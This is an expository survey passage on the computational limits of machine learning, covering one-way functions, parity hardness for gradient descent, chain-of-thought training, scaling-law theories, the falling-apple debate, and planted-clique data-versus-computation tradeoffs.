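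Levin search and AIXI-tl both use brute force to find solutions that the data is sufficient to identify. Whether an efficient method could do the same depends on whether one-way functions exist.

### Learning without one-way functions

In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Levin stated that an efficient version of universal induction is possible if one-way functions don't exist. They called it universal extrapolation but left out the details. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, supplied the missing proofs and connected the method to many other kinds of learning.

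The learner models its observations as the output of a general-purpose computer run for $t$ steps on a random string of bits $r$, which the computer treats as a program followed by data. A given 20-bit program appears at the start of about one random string in a million, and a 30-bit program at the start of one in a billion, so this process favours short programs, as Solomonoff did. Computing the output from $r$ is easy, and working backwards from the output is hard only if one-way functions exist. If none exist, the learner can efficiently find a random $r$ that would have produced its observations, then run the computer on that $r$ to predict what comes next.

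The learner also needs only a modest amount of data. Suppose $s$ bits of hidden information determine the source, and the learner's predicted probabilities for the next observation must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones at all but a fraction $\delta$ of positions. The learner then needs $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ observations, up to a constant factor. With $s = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.1, that is about a million observations.

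Some tasks require more than imitating the source. Suppose a label is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, whatever the input. A learner that imitates the source also guesses 1 with probability 2/3, so it is right with probability $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 = 5/9$, while one that always guesses 1 is right with probability 2/3. Hirahara and Nanashima close this gap by sampling many possible continuations and choosing the most common one.

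Pseudorandom functions would defeat all these learners, so the converse also holds, and learning of this broad kind is efficient if and only if one-way functions don't exist. For data from efficient processes, one-way functions are therefore the only obstacle to learning well on average.

Impagliazzo gave the name Pessiland to a world where NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. He chose the name because people there would have neither good general algorithms nor encryption. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest calling it "Learnabilica" instead. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, so our world is probably not Pessiland.

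Even in Learnabilica, the learner's running time would grow exponentially with the computational depth of the source's hidden information, which is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe that information with a program that runs quickly. Efficient processes rarely produce information with high computational depth, so slow cases should be rare, but they could exist. Hirahara and Nanashima also point out that an efficient version of Hutter's agent might still be impossible, because the agent must solve optimisation problems as well as make predictions. An AI could then forecast the results of any plan it considered but still be unable to find the best one.

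In a 2025 paper, Hirahara and Nanashima assume instead that NP problems are easy on average, which would also rule out one-way functions. They show that a single polynomial-time algorithm could then predict every source that an efficient program generates, including the rare ones with great depth. If $\delta$ is a fixed constant and the learner knows the sequence's length in advance, it needs at most a constant factor more data than the minimum for a learner with unlimited time.

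Another result in that paper requires no unproved assumption. It gives a family of polynomial-time predictors, with one setting for the time limit and one for the accuracy. If any efficient method can predict the next bit of a source to a given constant accuracy, some member of the family can too. In that sense, a universal method for learning whatever is efficiently learnable already exists. But Hirahara and Nanashima warn that it may be too slow to be practical, and it can't make an unlearnable source learnable.

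### What a model does with structure it can't find

In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) asks what a good model would do with a source whose structure no efficient learner can find. He represents a trained model by the probabilities it assigns to the next symbol. The model computes these probabilities quickly, and they are never zero.

A pseudorandom generator can expand a random 128-bit key into a million bits. A predictor with unlimited time could work out the key from the first few hundred bits and then predict the rest perfectly. But Fortnow proves that if an efficient model fits the generator's output at least as well as coin flips do, its probabilities must be almost identical to those of coin flips, so even the best-fitting efficient model predicts the whole sequence almost as if it were random.

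The proof uses the model's excess on a string, which is the number of bits the model would need to encode the string minus the number coin flips would need. By assumption, the average excess on the generator's output is zero or less. The excess is quick to compute, so its average on truly random strings must be almost the same. Otherwise, computing it would distinguish the generator from true randomness, which no efficient test can do. The average on truly random strings also can't be below zero, because no model beats coin flips on them. That average must therefore be almost exactly zero, which is possible only if the model's probabilities nearly match those of coin flips.

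Fortnow suggests that machine learning copes with a complicated world by assigning probabilities to whatever it can't work out. He has called a world in which machines do much of what P = NP would make possible, while encryption stays secure, "Optiland", and he thinks our world increasingly resembles it. The theorem offers some support for his view, since it shows that an efficient model needn't break down when it meets hidden structure. But it describes the best possible model, which training may not find.

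Fortnow gives an example where a good model exists but no efficient training method can be relied on to find it. Suppose each data point consists of an encrypted message followed by the original, always with the same key. A model with the key stored in its weights could quickly and accurately predict the second half from the first. But an efficient training method that could always find such models would break the cipher. Kalai and the LessWrong author feared that intelligence is also a program that takes little compute to run but is infeasible to find. The example proves that such programs exist if ciphers like this one are secure, but it doesn't prove that intelligence is one of them.

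### The sources the world supplies

If one-way functions exist, no amount of AI research will produce an efficient learner for every source. There could still be an efficient method for the sources people want to learn from, such as language, images and the behaviour of molecules.

The difficulty can depend greatly on the source. For rules like the bank's but with many lists joined by "or", the best known learning algorithm for arbitrary sources takes roughly $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps, where $n$ is the number of facts. When each fact is an independent coin flip, a much faster method described by Servedio takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps at a fixed accuracy. The learner can then ignore long lists, because a list of 30 conditions is satisfied by only about one in a billion inputs. Pitt and Valiant also rely on specially constructed sources in their hardness proofs, and they say that natural sources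 may be easier.

Cryptographers design their functions to hide structure, and there is no obvious reason why natural processes would hide theirs. This suggests that natural processes may be learnable but doesn't prove it, because a complicated physical process might scramble its inputs as thoroughly as a cipher does.

Some direct evidence also comes from 2018 experiments by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier, which Hirahara and Nanashima cite. Blier and Ollivier used deep learning models to compress data by predicting each part from the parts before it. The models compressed their training data very well, even after accounting for their own huge number of parameters. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that efficient compression of this kind is possible exactly when the next bit can be predicted efficiently to a constant accuracy. So the data in these experiments must have contained a good deal of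 structure that an efficient learner could find.

However, full learnability requires compressing the data almost to its entropy, the part that is truly random, and nobody knows the entropy of human language or of most natural data. The errors that remain in a good model's predictions could be due to chance, to structure that a better method would find, or to structure that no efficient method can find. Better methods can gradually reveal how much of the error comes from findable structure. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient test can always distinguish the structure that efficient methods can't find from chance.

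## Which tasks are hard for the training methods in use

Developers train nearly all current AI systems by gradient descent. An efficient learning method may exist for each source of data that people care about, but that method might not be gradient descent. If gradient descent fails on an important task, progress on that task must wait until someone changes the method or the data. Theorists usually look for such failures using parity, a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of certain input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

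### Parity and the limits of averages

Suppose each input has three bits, and a learner has to work out which of them count towards the label. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits that count are 1, and 0 otherwise. Let $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ counts and 0 if it doesn't. If the input 110 has the label 1, then $s_1+s_2$ is odd. If 011 also has the label 1, then $s_2+s_3$ is odd, and if 111 has the label 0, then $s_1+s_2+s_3$ is even. Since $s_1+s_2$ is odd and $s_1+s_2+s_3$ is even, $s_3$ is 1. Then $s_2$ is 0 and $s_1$ is 1, so the label is the parity of bits 1 and 3.

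This is Gaussian elimination, the usual way of solving simultaneous equations, except that it tracks only whether each number is odd or even. With $d$ bits it needs slightly more than $d$ examples and about $d^3$ steps. For a parity on 100 bits, that is about a million steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

Gradient descent instead works out, for each parameter, how a small change would affect the error on each example, then averages over the examples. In the 1990s Michael Kearns defined a model of learning in which the learner never sees an individual example. It can only make statistical queries, which are requests for the average of some quantity over the data, and each answer may be off by a small tolerance.

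Averages over random inputs give a learner almost no information about which parity it is trying to learn. The parity of bits 1 and 3 differs from the parity of bits 1, 3 and 7 exactly when bit 7 is 1, which happens half the time. Any two different parities agree on half of all inputs for the same reason. A guess with one wrong bit therefore scores no better than a guess with fifty, so the learner can't tell when it is getting closer to the right set of bits.

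Better-designed queries have the same problem. For any quantity that stays between −1 and 1, the squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation above 0.001 with at most a million parities. With a tolerance of 0.001, each query can therefore rule out at most a million candidates. There are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ parities on 100 bits, so finding the right one can take about $10^{24}$ queries, or roughly 40 million years at a billion queries a second.

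Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved a version of this for gradients. Suppose the target is a random parity on $d$ bits, and fix the network's weights at any values. The variance of the gradient across the possible targets is then at most

$$\frac{G^2}{2^d}$$

where $G$ measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. The typical difference between gradients is the square root of this, which is at most $G/33{,}000$ for 30 bits and about $G/10^{15}$ for 100 bits. So the network takes almost the same step whichever parity produced the labels. Making the network deeper or wider doesn't help, unless $G$ becomes astronomically large.

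To prove that training fails, theorists also assume that each gradient contains a tiny error, which an adversary may choose. No adversary chooses ordinary rounding errors, so experiments are needed to show whether training fails in practice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to learn parities on $d$ bits, using one hidden layer of $10d$ units, which is enough to represent any such parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as $d$ rose, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance. Gaussian elimination can learn a 30-bit parity from a few dozen examples in about 27,000 steps.

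### How far the barrier extends

Learning a parity is hard here because of the training method. Another algorithm, Gaussian elimination, solves the same problem easily, and a current language model that can run code could write a program to do it. The theorem applies only to learning a parity by adjusting weights.

Parity is probably hard for every algorithm to learn when some labels are wrong. Gaussian elimination adds equations together, so a few wrong labels soon corrupt the whole solution. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers believe no algorithm can learn noisy parities efficiently, and that several cryptographic schemes depend on this assumption.

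Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, also point out that the negative result on parity applies only to full gradient descent, which averages over all the data at every step. In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which averages over a small batch. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that SGD can learn parities efficiently from a complicated, carefully chosen set of initial weights. Nobody trains useful systems that way, but their result means the theory doesn't rule out every form of gradient training.

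Another gap was that the query bounds show only that each method fails on some parity, but don't explain why networks also struggle with a particular one, such as the parity of all the input bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, filled this gap for networks with one hidden layer by proving that a slightly noisy form of gradient descent fails on every fixed parity above a minimal size. The architecture still matters, however. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one bit at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits.

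*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) generalizes the worst-case result. If a class of networks can represent every parity, it contains targets that full gradient descent can't learn in polynomially many steps. Standard networks meet this condition even when their width is only proportional to the number of input bits. But the paper also stresses that gradient descent may learn most targets efficiently. Because the theorem applies to almost any network large enough to be useful, it can't be used to predict which practical tasks will be hard.

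### Sparse parity and hidden progress

In a sparse parity, only $k$ of the $n$ input bits affect the label. If $k$ is 10 and $n$ is 100, there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ candidate sets of bits. Each wrong set has a 50% chance of matching any given example, so 51 examples are enough to identify the right one with 99% confidence. But for a fixed $k$, the number of statistical queries needed to find the set grows roughly as $n^k$.

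Barak and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can find the right set on small problems, with $n$ of 10, 20 or 30 and $k$ of 2, 3 or 4. They tried 15 network designs with batches of between 1 and 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of $n$, with a larger power for larger $k$. So the networks came fairly close to the best a statistical-query learner can do, although the training setup didn't specify that only a few bits mattered. The scaling got worse on larger problems.

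In most runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. In a million runs of one setup, none succeeded in much less than the typical time. This suggests that the network was not guessing at random until it got lucky, because lucky guesses would sometimes come early. The time a run took also depended mostly on the network's initial weights, and much less on which examples it saw.

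The theory suggests instead that training makes gradual progress before the error falls. Consider a single unit that starts with equal weights on all its inputs. For $k = 4$ and $n = 100$, the gradient differs between bits that affect the correct answer and bits that don't by very roughly one part in a thousand. That difference is too small to affect the network's answers, but about a million examples are enough to detect it. Each step strengthens the right weights slightly, and the error falls only once they dominate. Barak and colleagues confirmed this by tracking how far individual weights had moved from their initial values, and they found steady progress while the error was still flat. They also proved that a simplified network spends nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49%.

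A long plateau in the error is therefore poor evidence either that a system has reached its limit or that a breakthrough is coming, because the error looks the same whether or not the system is making progress. Extra hardware doesn't necessarily shorten the plateau. Barak and colleagues found that widening the network stopped helping beyond a certain point, because each training step builds on the last. Random guessing, by contrast, would finish sooner with more hardware because the guesses can run in parallel.

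These were tiny problems, and Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent tasks such as writing programs contain parity-like searches. Parity is extreme because a partly correct answer earns no credit, unlike in most work that people do. For example, a program that passes seven tests out of ten is usually closer to correct than one that passes none.

### Showing the steps

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tried a task made of two easy parts. Each example had $k$ small images, each containing one line, and the label depended on whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. When the network was trained only on this label, it learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When it was also trained on the direction of each line, 2,500 steps were enough for every $k$ they tested.

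Training data that includes the correct result of every intermediate step greatly reduces the search needed to learn the parity of 10 bits among 100. The learner can build the answer in nine steps, each of which combines two earlier values into a new one. It chooses from 100 values at the first step, which make 4,950 pairs, and from 108 values at the ninth, which make 5,778. It can test each pair separately, because the right pair always matches the step's correct result, while a wrong one matches half the time. Over all nine steps there are about 48,000 pairs to test, compared with 17 trillion candidates for the whole parity.

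Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network can learn parities in polynomial time by SGD if the data includes the intermediate results. They extended the result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Any such function can be written as a circuit of simple gates, each depending on only a few earlier values, so the network can learn one gate at a time from labels for each gate. These functions include pseudorandom functions, which are unlearnable without such labels if one-way functions exist. The result also makes precise Guerzhoy's remark that learning a cipher may become much easier when the examples include the intermediate steps.

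They also tested a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, at about the size of Google's 2018 model BERT. The answer depended on half of the input bits. The transformer learned the 32-bit task easily with intermediate results, but without them it still hadn't learned the task after more than two million training steps.

Small errors can still add up over a long chain of steps. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. With nine steps and an error rate of 0.1% each, the chance is at most 0.9%. With 1,000 such steps, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

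*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies the same idea in a one-layer transformer. In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Kim and Suzuki proved that one gradient update is enough if the model is given the correct earlier steps while it learns each new one, which is called teacher forcing. If the model has to build on its own earlier steps instead, early mistakes ruin the later ones. They dealt with this by adding a check that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones give informative results. The model then learns one level of the calculation per update and needs $\log_2 k$ updates, or five when the answer depends on $k = 32$ bits.

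The experiments used 64-bit inputs and 100,000 examples. When 32 of the bits were relevant, a model trained only on final answers did no better than chance. A model trained on the steps, without teacher forcing or the check, improved on the early steps but never on the final answer. With either teacher forcing or the check added, the model solved the problem.

Two details make these results less impressive than they sound. Kim and Suzuki built the network to compute the parity of any two values it selects, so training only has to find the right pairs. Even without teacher forcing, the training data also contains the correct result of every step, and someone who can write those results already knows which bits the parity depends on.

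Intermediate steps are a very efficient way to teach a known method, but the theorems don't show how a learner would discover the steps. A model could try many chains of thought and be rewarded for those that end in the right answer. On parity this doesn't help at first, because a chain with one wrong pair usually computes a different parity, which gives the right answer half the time, the same as random guessing. The reward becomes useful only once the model sometimes produces a completely correct chain, or if partly correct chains earn some credit.

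Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, argues that the structure of a task's feedback limits progress more than model size or the choice of algorithm does. A model that learns to imitate existing programs gets a correction at every token, while one that learns by reinforcement often gets a single bit of feedback, depending on whether the finished program passes its tests. Zhao accepts that reasoning models trained by reinforcement have done very well at code and mathematics, but attributes this to their earlier training on human text and to careful checking of their output.

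This argument is conceptual, but it fits the parity experiments. Zhao's ranking puts tasks with immediate, certain verification at the top and describes their progress with scale as predictable. It leaves out a further condition, that failed attempts must give some clue about what to change. A cipher key is quick to verify, but a wrong guess gives no such clue, as with the combination lock.

### How abrupt gains add up to a smooth curve

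A model's average error usually falls along a smooth power law as model size, training data or training time increases. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this smooth curve is the sum of many sudden drops, which would reconcile it with the long plateaus and sudden drops seen in sparse parity.

They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. They call these skills quanta. Some are useful far more often than others, and the $k$-th most common one helps on a fraction of examples proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, for some positive number $\alpha$. If a model learns skills in order of frequency and has learned the first $n$, its remaining avoidable error is the sum of the frequencies of all the others:

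$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a power law in $n$. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the model's size, so error also follows a power law in size. For data, suppose a model learns a skill once it has seen a fixed number of relevant examples. Rarer skills then need larger datasets, and $n$ grows in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power $1/(\alpha+1)$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a model trained on ten times as much data learns about 5.2 times as many skills, which roughly halves the avoidable error.

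Michaud and colleagues tested this with 500 sparse parities, each computed from a different set of three out of 100 bits. Extra input bits specified which parity to compute. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the most common parity appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The network learned each parity fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average error fell smoothly along a power law.

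Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved something similar without assuming in advance that the network learns each skill suddenly and separately. Their target is a sum of many components, and the $p$-th has strength $p^{-\beta}$. Let $m$ be the squared overlap between one unit of the network and the component it will eventually match, so that $m$ is close to 0 at first and 1 at the end. In a simple case, early training follows

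$$\frac{dm}{dt} \approx 8am^2$$

where $a$ is the component's strength. Growth is slow while $m$ is small and then speeds up sharply. With 2,048 input dimensions, $m$ starts at around 0.05%. After 90% of the waiting time it has reached only about 0.5%, and it rises to nearly 1 soon after the wait ends.

Weaker components have longer waits, in proportion to $p^\beta$ if the step size stays fixed. Ren and colleagues show that these staggered jumps add up to a power law for the total error. In their simulation with 1,024 components and $\beta = 0.8$, the total error fell smoothly at roughly the predicted rate until the network ran out of units.

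Theories of this type can each predict a smooth total curve but differ on how quickly new skills arrive. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model of Michaud and colleagues accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast error falls with training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which the time to reach the $p$-th skill is proportional to $p$ under certain common variants of gradient descent. The table compares these theories with a case where each skill takes twice as long as the last. The exponents come from each study's own experiments, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

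| Theory | Time to learn skill $p$ | 10th skill | 100th skill | 1,000th skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, $\beta = 0.8$ | $p^{0.8}$ | 6 | 40 | 251 |
| Domino model | $p$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Michaud and colleagues, $\alpha = 0.4$ | $p^{1.4}$ | 25 | 631 | about 15,800 |
| Doubling each time | $2^{p-1}$ | 512 | about $6 \times 10^{29}$ | about $5 \times 10^{300}$ |

(Times are multiples of the time for the first skill.)

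We can't tell from a smooth curve for total error which row is right. Suppose that each skill takes twice as long to learn as the one before and removes half as much error. After time $t$ the model has learned about $\log_2 t$ skills, and the remaining error is roughly proportional to $1/t$. The error follows a smooth power law even though the model gains only one skill each time the training time doubles. To infer the pace of new abilities from a scaling curve, we need separate evidence about how much each ability contributes to the error.

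### The order in which skills appear

It is still unclear whether language models learn in separate chunks. Michaud and colleagues measured how well Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters predicted individual tokens. The error fell abruptly at a particular model size for some tokens, but for most it fell at several sizes. They explain the gradual cases by saying that most predictions draw on many skills. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete units. The abrupt cases could be noise, because the study had only one trained model of each size.

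They then grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model's gradients responded to them. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. If group sizes follow a power law, the theory predicts an exponent of about −1.08. They measured about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) offers a rival model in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

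If the picture of separate skills is roughly right, models learn common skills before rare ones. The ability to do a task will seem to appear suddenly if the task depends on one skill, or on several of similar frequency, but will improve gradually if the task draws on skills of very different frequencies. Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could forecast a new ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Nobody has a reliable way to make that estimate yet, and the forecast would also fail if some skills depend on others, which Michaud and colleagues think is plausible.

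A network can have a low average error without having learned rare skills. In the experiment with 500 parities, the rarer half made up only about 2.3% of the examples, so a network that learned none of them and guessed would be wrong on just over 1% of all examples. If the abilities needed for AI research are similarly rare in ordinary text, a model's average error could keep falling as predicted while it lacked those abilities, or barely change when it learned them.

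Developers can change the order in which a model learns skills by adding examples of the ones they want, if the model learns those skills late because examples are rare. But all 500 parities in the experiment used three bits, so none was much harder to find than the others. There are about a hundred million times as many ways to choose 10 bits from 100 as to choose three, and more examples with only final answers wouldn't help gradient descent find the right 10. Someone would have to supply the intermediate steps, or the model would have to find them some other way.

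## How much can be inferred from little data

A few dozen examples are enough to identify a sparse parity, but gradient descent may need an enormous number of steps to find it. The same gap between having enough data and finding the answer comes up in a long-running argument about how much physics a superintelligence could work out from a video of a falling apple. An AI that needs very little data could make discoveries as fast as it can think, instead of having to wait for new experiments.

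### The falling apple

Yudkowsky started the argument in 2008 with a short story, *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker at a rate of one bit per second. They transmit some four million bits in about a month and a half, and a second batch arrives ten years later. People spend years analysing each batch and work out much of the physics of the senders' universe, long before the senders, who think far more slowly, try to teach them the word "rock".

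Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". He accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But this limit still allows a great deal to be inferred from little data, since twenty perfectly informative bits could pick out one theory from a million.

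Critics have objected that the frames don't single out the right theory, and that even if they do, finding it takes too much computation.

### Rival theories that fit the same frames

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argues that three video frames of the apple don't contain enough information. An AI might work out from the frames that the apple is a three-dimensional object and that it speeds up as it falls. But the apple could move the same way if the ground exerted a constant force on everything, or if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. Three frames can't even show that the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three heights exactly.

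Extra frames soon stop helping. According to Newton, apples attract each other, but two apples falling side by side show no sign of it. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is several billion times stronger. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple by about a nanometre. (titotal gives a tenth of that, having forgotten to divide the force by the apple's mass.)

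General relativity is even harder to detect. Its predictions for an apple falling on Earth differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion. The early evidence for it came from Mercury's orbit, which drifts from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from starlight passing close to the Sun during an eclipse. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts just to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. titotal concludes that an AI could discover the laws of physics much faster than people did, but not "without the actual experiments".

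Some commenters reply that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory for a mind used to curved geometry. In that case, a reasoner should keep both theories until evidence distinguishes them. One commenter adds that Yudkowsky has put the laws of physics at about 500 bits, while an image can contain millions. However, the laws don't predict any pixels on their own. As another commenter points out, the AI also needs a description of the camera, the planet and the apple, which is far longer than the laws. Universal induction favours short programs, so it might select the wrong laws if they made the pixels easier to describe.

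Yudkowsky's claim is hard to refute as he worded it, because a reasoner that goes through every short theory is already considering general relativity before it sees any frames. On titotal's stronger reading, the AI would give the theory a fairly high probability, and that claim is almost certainly wrong. The stronger reading is the one that matters for forecasts, because an AI can't build much on a theory that is only one of countless possibilities.

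### Enough data and too much computation

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* is a 2023 post by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked on AI at Amazon and Google Brain. It grants for the sake of argument that the frames are sufficient, but distinguishes the "maximum inference", everything that follows from the data, from what a reasoner can work out. Even if the laws of physics take only 500 bits, there are about $3 \times 10^{150}$ strings of that length to search. The author argues that intelligent systems avoid such searches by reusing what they have already learned, so a system that starts with no knowledge has to build it up step by step.

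The post's main example is the travelling salesman problem. The author claims that solving it for a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifespan of the universe, but researchers have solved instances with tens of thousands of stops. The author concedes that nobody has defined "discovering gravity" well enough to say how much computation it takes, and that it might be easy. When a commenter asked how slow "slow" is, the author had no rigorous answer. We can infer little about calendar time from a minimum number of steps anyway, because a machine might take each step very quickly.

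*Challenge*, a puzzle on LessWrong, asks readers to find a short program that generates a particular file. Readers had quickly solved an earlier puzzle whose program was about as long, but the author expected this one to be extremely hard. The program takes nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop, so one laptop could test about 50,000 programs that slow in a year, only enough to try every 15-bit program. Solvers therefore have to find clues in the file.

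### A hidden clique among a million people

Computer scientists have studied a cleaner example called the planted clique. It starts with a network of $n$ people in which a coin flip decides whether each pair are friends. Someone then secretly picks $k$ people and makes them all friends with one another. Such a group is called a clique, and the task is to find it.

Cliques also form by chance. The expected number of accidental cliques with $k$ members is

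$$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}$$

The expected number of accidental cliques of size $k$ is the number of possible groups of $k$ people multiplied by the chance that all $k(k-1)/2$ pairs in a group are friends. In large networks, the biggest accidental clique has close to $2\log_2 n$ members, or about 40 when $n$ is a million. For $k = 45$, the expected number is about $10^{-84}$. According to *The Landscape of the Planted Clique Problem* (2019), a planted clique above the $2\log_2 n$ threshold is almost certainly the only clique of its size, so the network contains enough information to identify it.

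But there are about $10^{214}$ groups of 45 people to check. It is quicker to look for people with unusually many friends. Each person has about 500,000 friends, and this number typically varies by about 500. Belonging to a clique of 45 adds only about 22 friends, far too few to notice. Belonging to a clique of 1,000 adds about 500, still too few to identify each member by counting friends, but methods that use the whole pattern of friendships can find a clique of about this size. Known efficient methods can find a clique among $n$ people only if it has around $\sqrt{n}$ members or more.

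Algorithms can find somewhat smaller cliques if they use more computation. One way is to guess two members of the clique and keep only the people who are friends with both. If the guess is right, this leaves about a quarter of the network, including the whole clique. Since $\sqrt{n/4}$ is half of $\sqrt{n}$, we can then find a clique half as big. But for cliques of around $\sqrt{n}$ people, both guesses are right only about once in $n$ attempts, so in a network of a million people, finding a clique half as big takes about a million times as much computation.

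*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reduces this running time somewhat and gives the best known trade-off. The table applies its results to a million people and a computer that takes 100 billion steps a second. It leaves out constant factors, so the real times would be longer.

| Smallest clique found | Steps | Time |
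|---|---|---|
| 607 | $n^2$, or $10^{12}$ | 10 seconds |
| 332 | $n^{2.37}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ | 28 minutes |
| 152 | $n^{3.25}$, or about $3 \times 10^{19}$ | 10 years |
| 76 | $n^{4.20}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 5 million years |

Nobody has proved that finding small cliques must be this hard, but Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, surveys the best evidence for it. A large family of methods, including counting triangles and similar small patterns, provably fails when the clique is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. These methods tend to match the best known algorithms on problems of this type, so beating them would probably take a major breakthrough, though Wein warns against overconfidence. Similar gaps seem to exist in more practical problems, such as finding communities in networks.

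### Replacing computation with data

More data can make the clique easy to find. Suppose we see the network on 20 days. The 45 members of the clique stay friends throughout, while new coin flips decide all the other friendships each day. We keep only the friendships that appear on all 20 days. An accidental friendship survives with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, so each person keeps about one accidental friend. Each clique member also keeps 44 friends in the clique, which makes the members easy to spot. Going through all 20 networks takes about $10^{13}$ steps, or less than two minutes on the same computer.

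Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, proved that data can replace computation in this way if NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithms. Their proof uses a satisfiability formula with $n$ variables. Each useful example names the formula and reveals one bit of an encoded version of its solution (the alphabetically first one, if there are several). One such example determines the whole solution, because it names the formula, but the learner has to solve the formula to find it. With a number of examples proportional to $n$, the learner has seen most of the encoded bits and can look them up.

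A few examples aren't enough for a fast learner. Suppose one could learn from only 20. To solve a formula, someone could write 20 examples with the revealed bits left blank and run the learner on all $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways of filling them in. When the blanks are filled in correctly, the learner produces a mostly correct rule. Because the encoding is an error-correcting code, that rule is enough to recover the whole solution, which is easy to check. A fast learner that needed few examples could therefore solve satisfiability quickly, contradicting the assumption that satisfiability is hard. There is no contradiction if the learner needs many examples, because $n$ examples give $2^n$ ways to fill in the blanks, which is too many to try when $n$ is large.

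Under this assumption, any learner that uses only about $\log n$ examples needs more than polynomial time, while about $n$ examples are enough to finish in about $n$ steps. Blanc and colleagues also give a stronger version, in which the learner needs exponential time even with a small fixed fraction of $n$ examples. That version assumes satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, so it would fail if the reported refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds up.

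This problem is artificial, because the examples reveal parts of the answer. *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) presents a more natural one. For example, a learner might have to predict whether someone will click on an advert from a search query of at most three words, out of a vocabulary of $n$. The rule gives each word a weight and predicts a click if the weights of the words in the query add up to more than a threshold. If some rule of this type is always right, it is easy to find. But clicks are noisy, so no rule is always right, and the learner has to find one that is almost as accurate as the best.

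For a fixed accuracy and a vocabulary of $n$ words, about $n$ examples are enough for a learner with unlimited time, and about $n^2$ are enough for an efficient one. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the efficient learner uses roughly 10,000 times as much data. Daniely and colleagues show that about $n$ examples are too few for any efficient learner if it is hard to certify that random satisfiability formulas have no solution. More data makes the computation easier because, with about $n^3$ examples, a learner can record the most common outcome for each combination of words instead of finding weights.

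But data can't always replace computation. If one-way functions exist, an efficient learner can't predict a pseudorandom function however many examples it sees.

### When a fast reasoner has to wait

If an AI has to search through $2^n$ equally plausible theories, thinking a million times faster lets it test a million times as many in the same time. An experiment that provides 20 usable bits of information helps about as much, because it cuts the number of theories left to test by a factor of about a million. So an AI may reach a point where running an experiment would give it the answer much sooner than thinking for longer, even if the data it already has determines it. How fast it progresses then depends on how long experiments take, such as growing cells in a dish or, in AI research, completing training runs.

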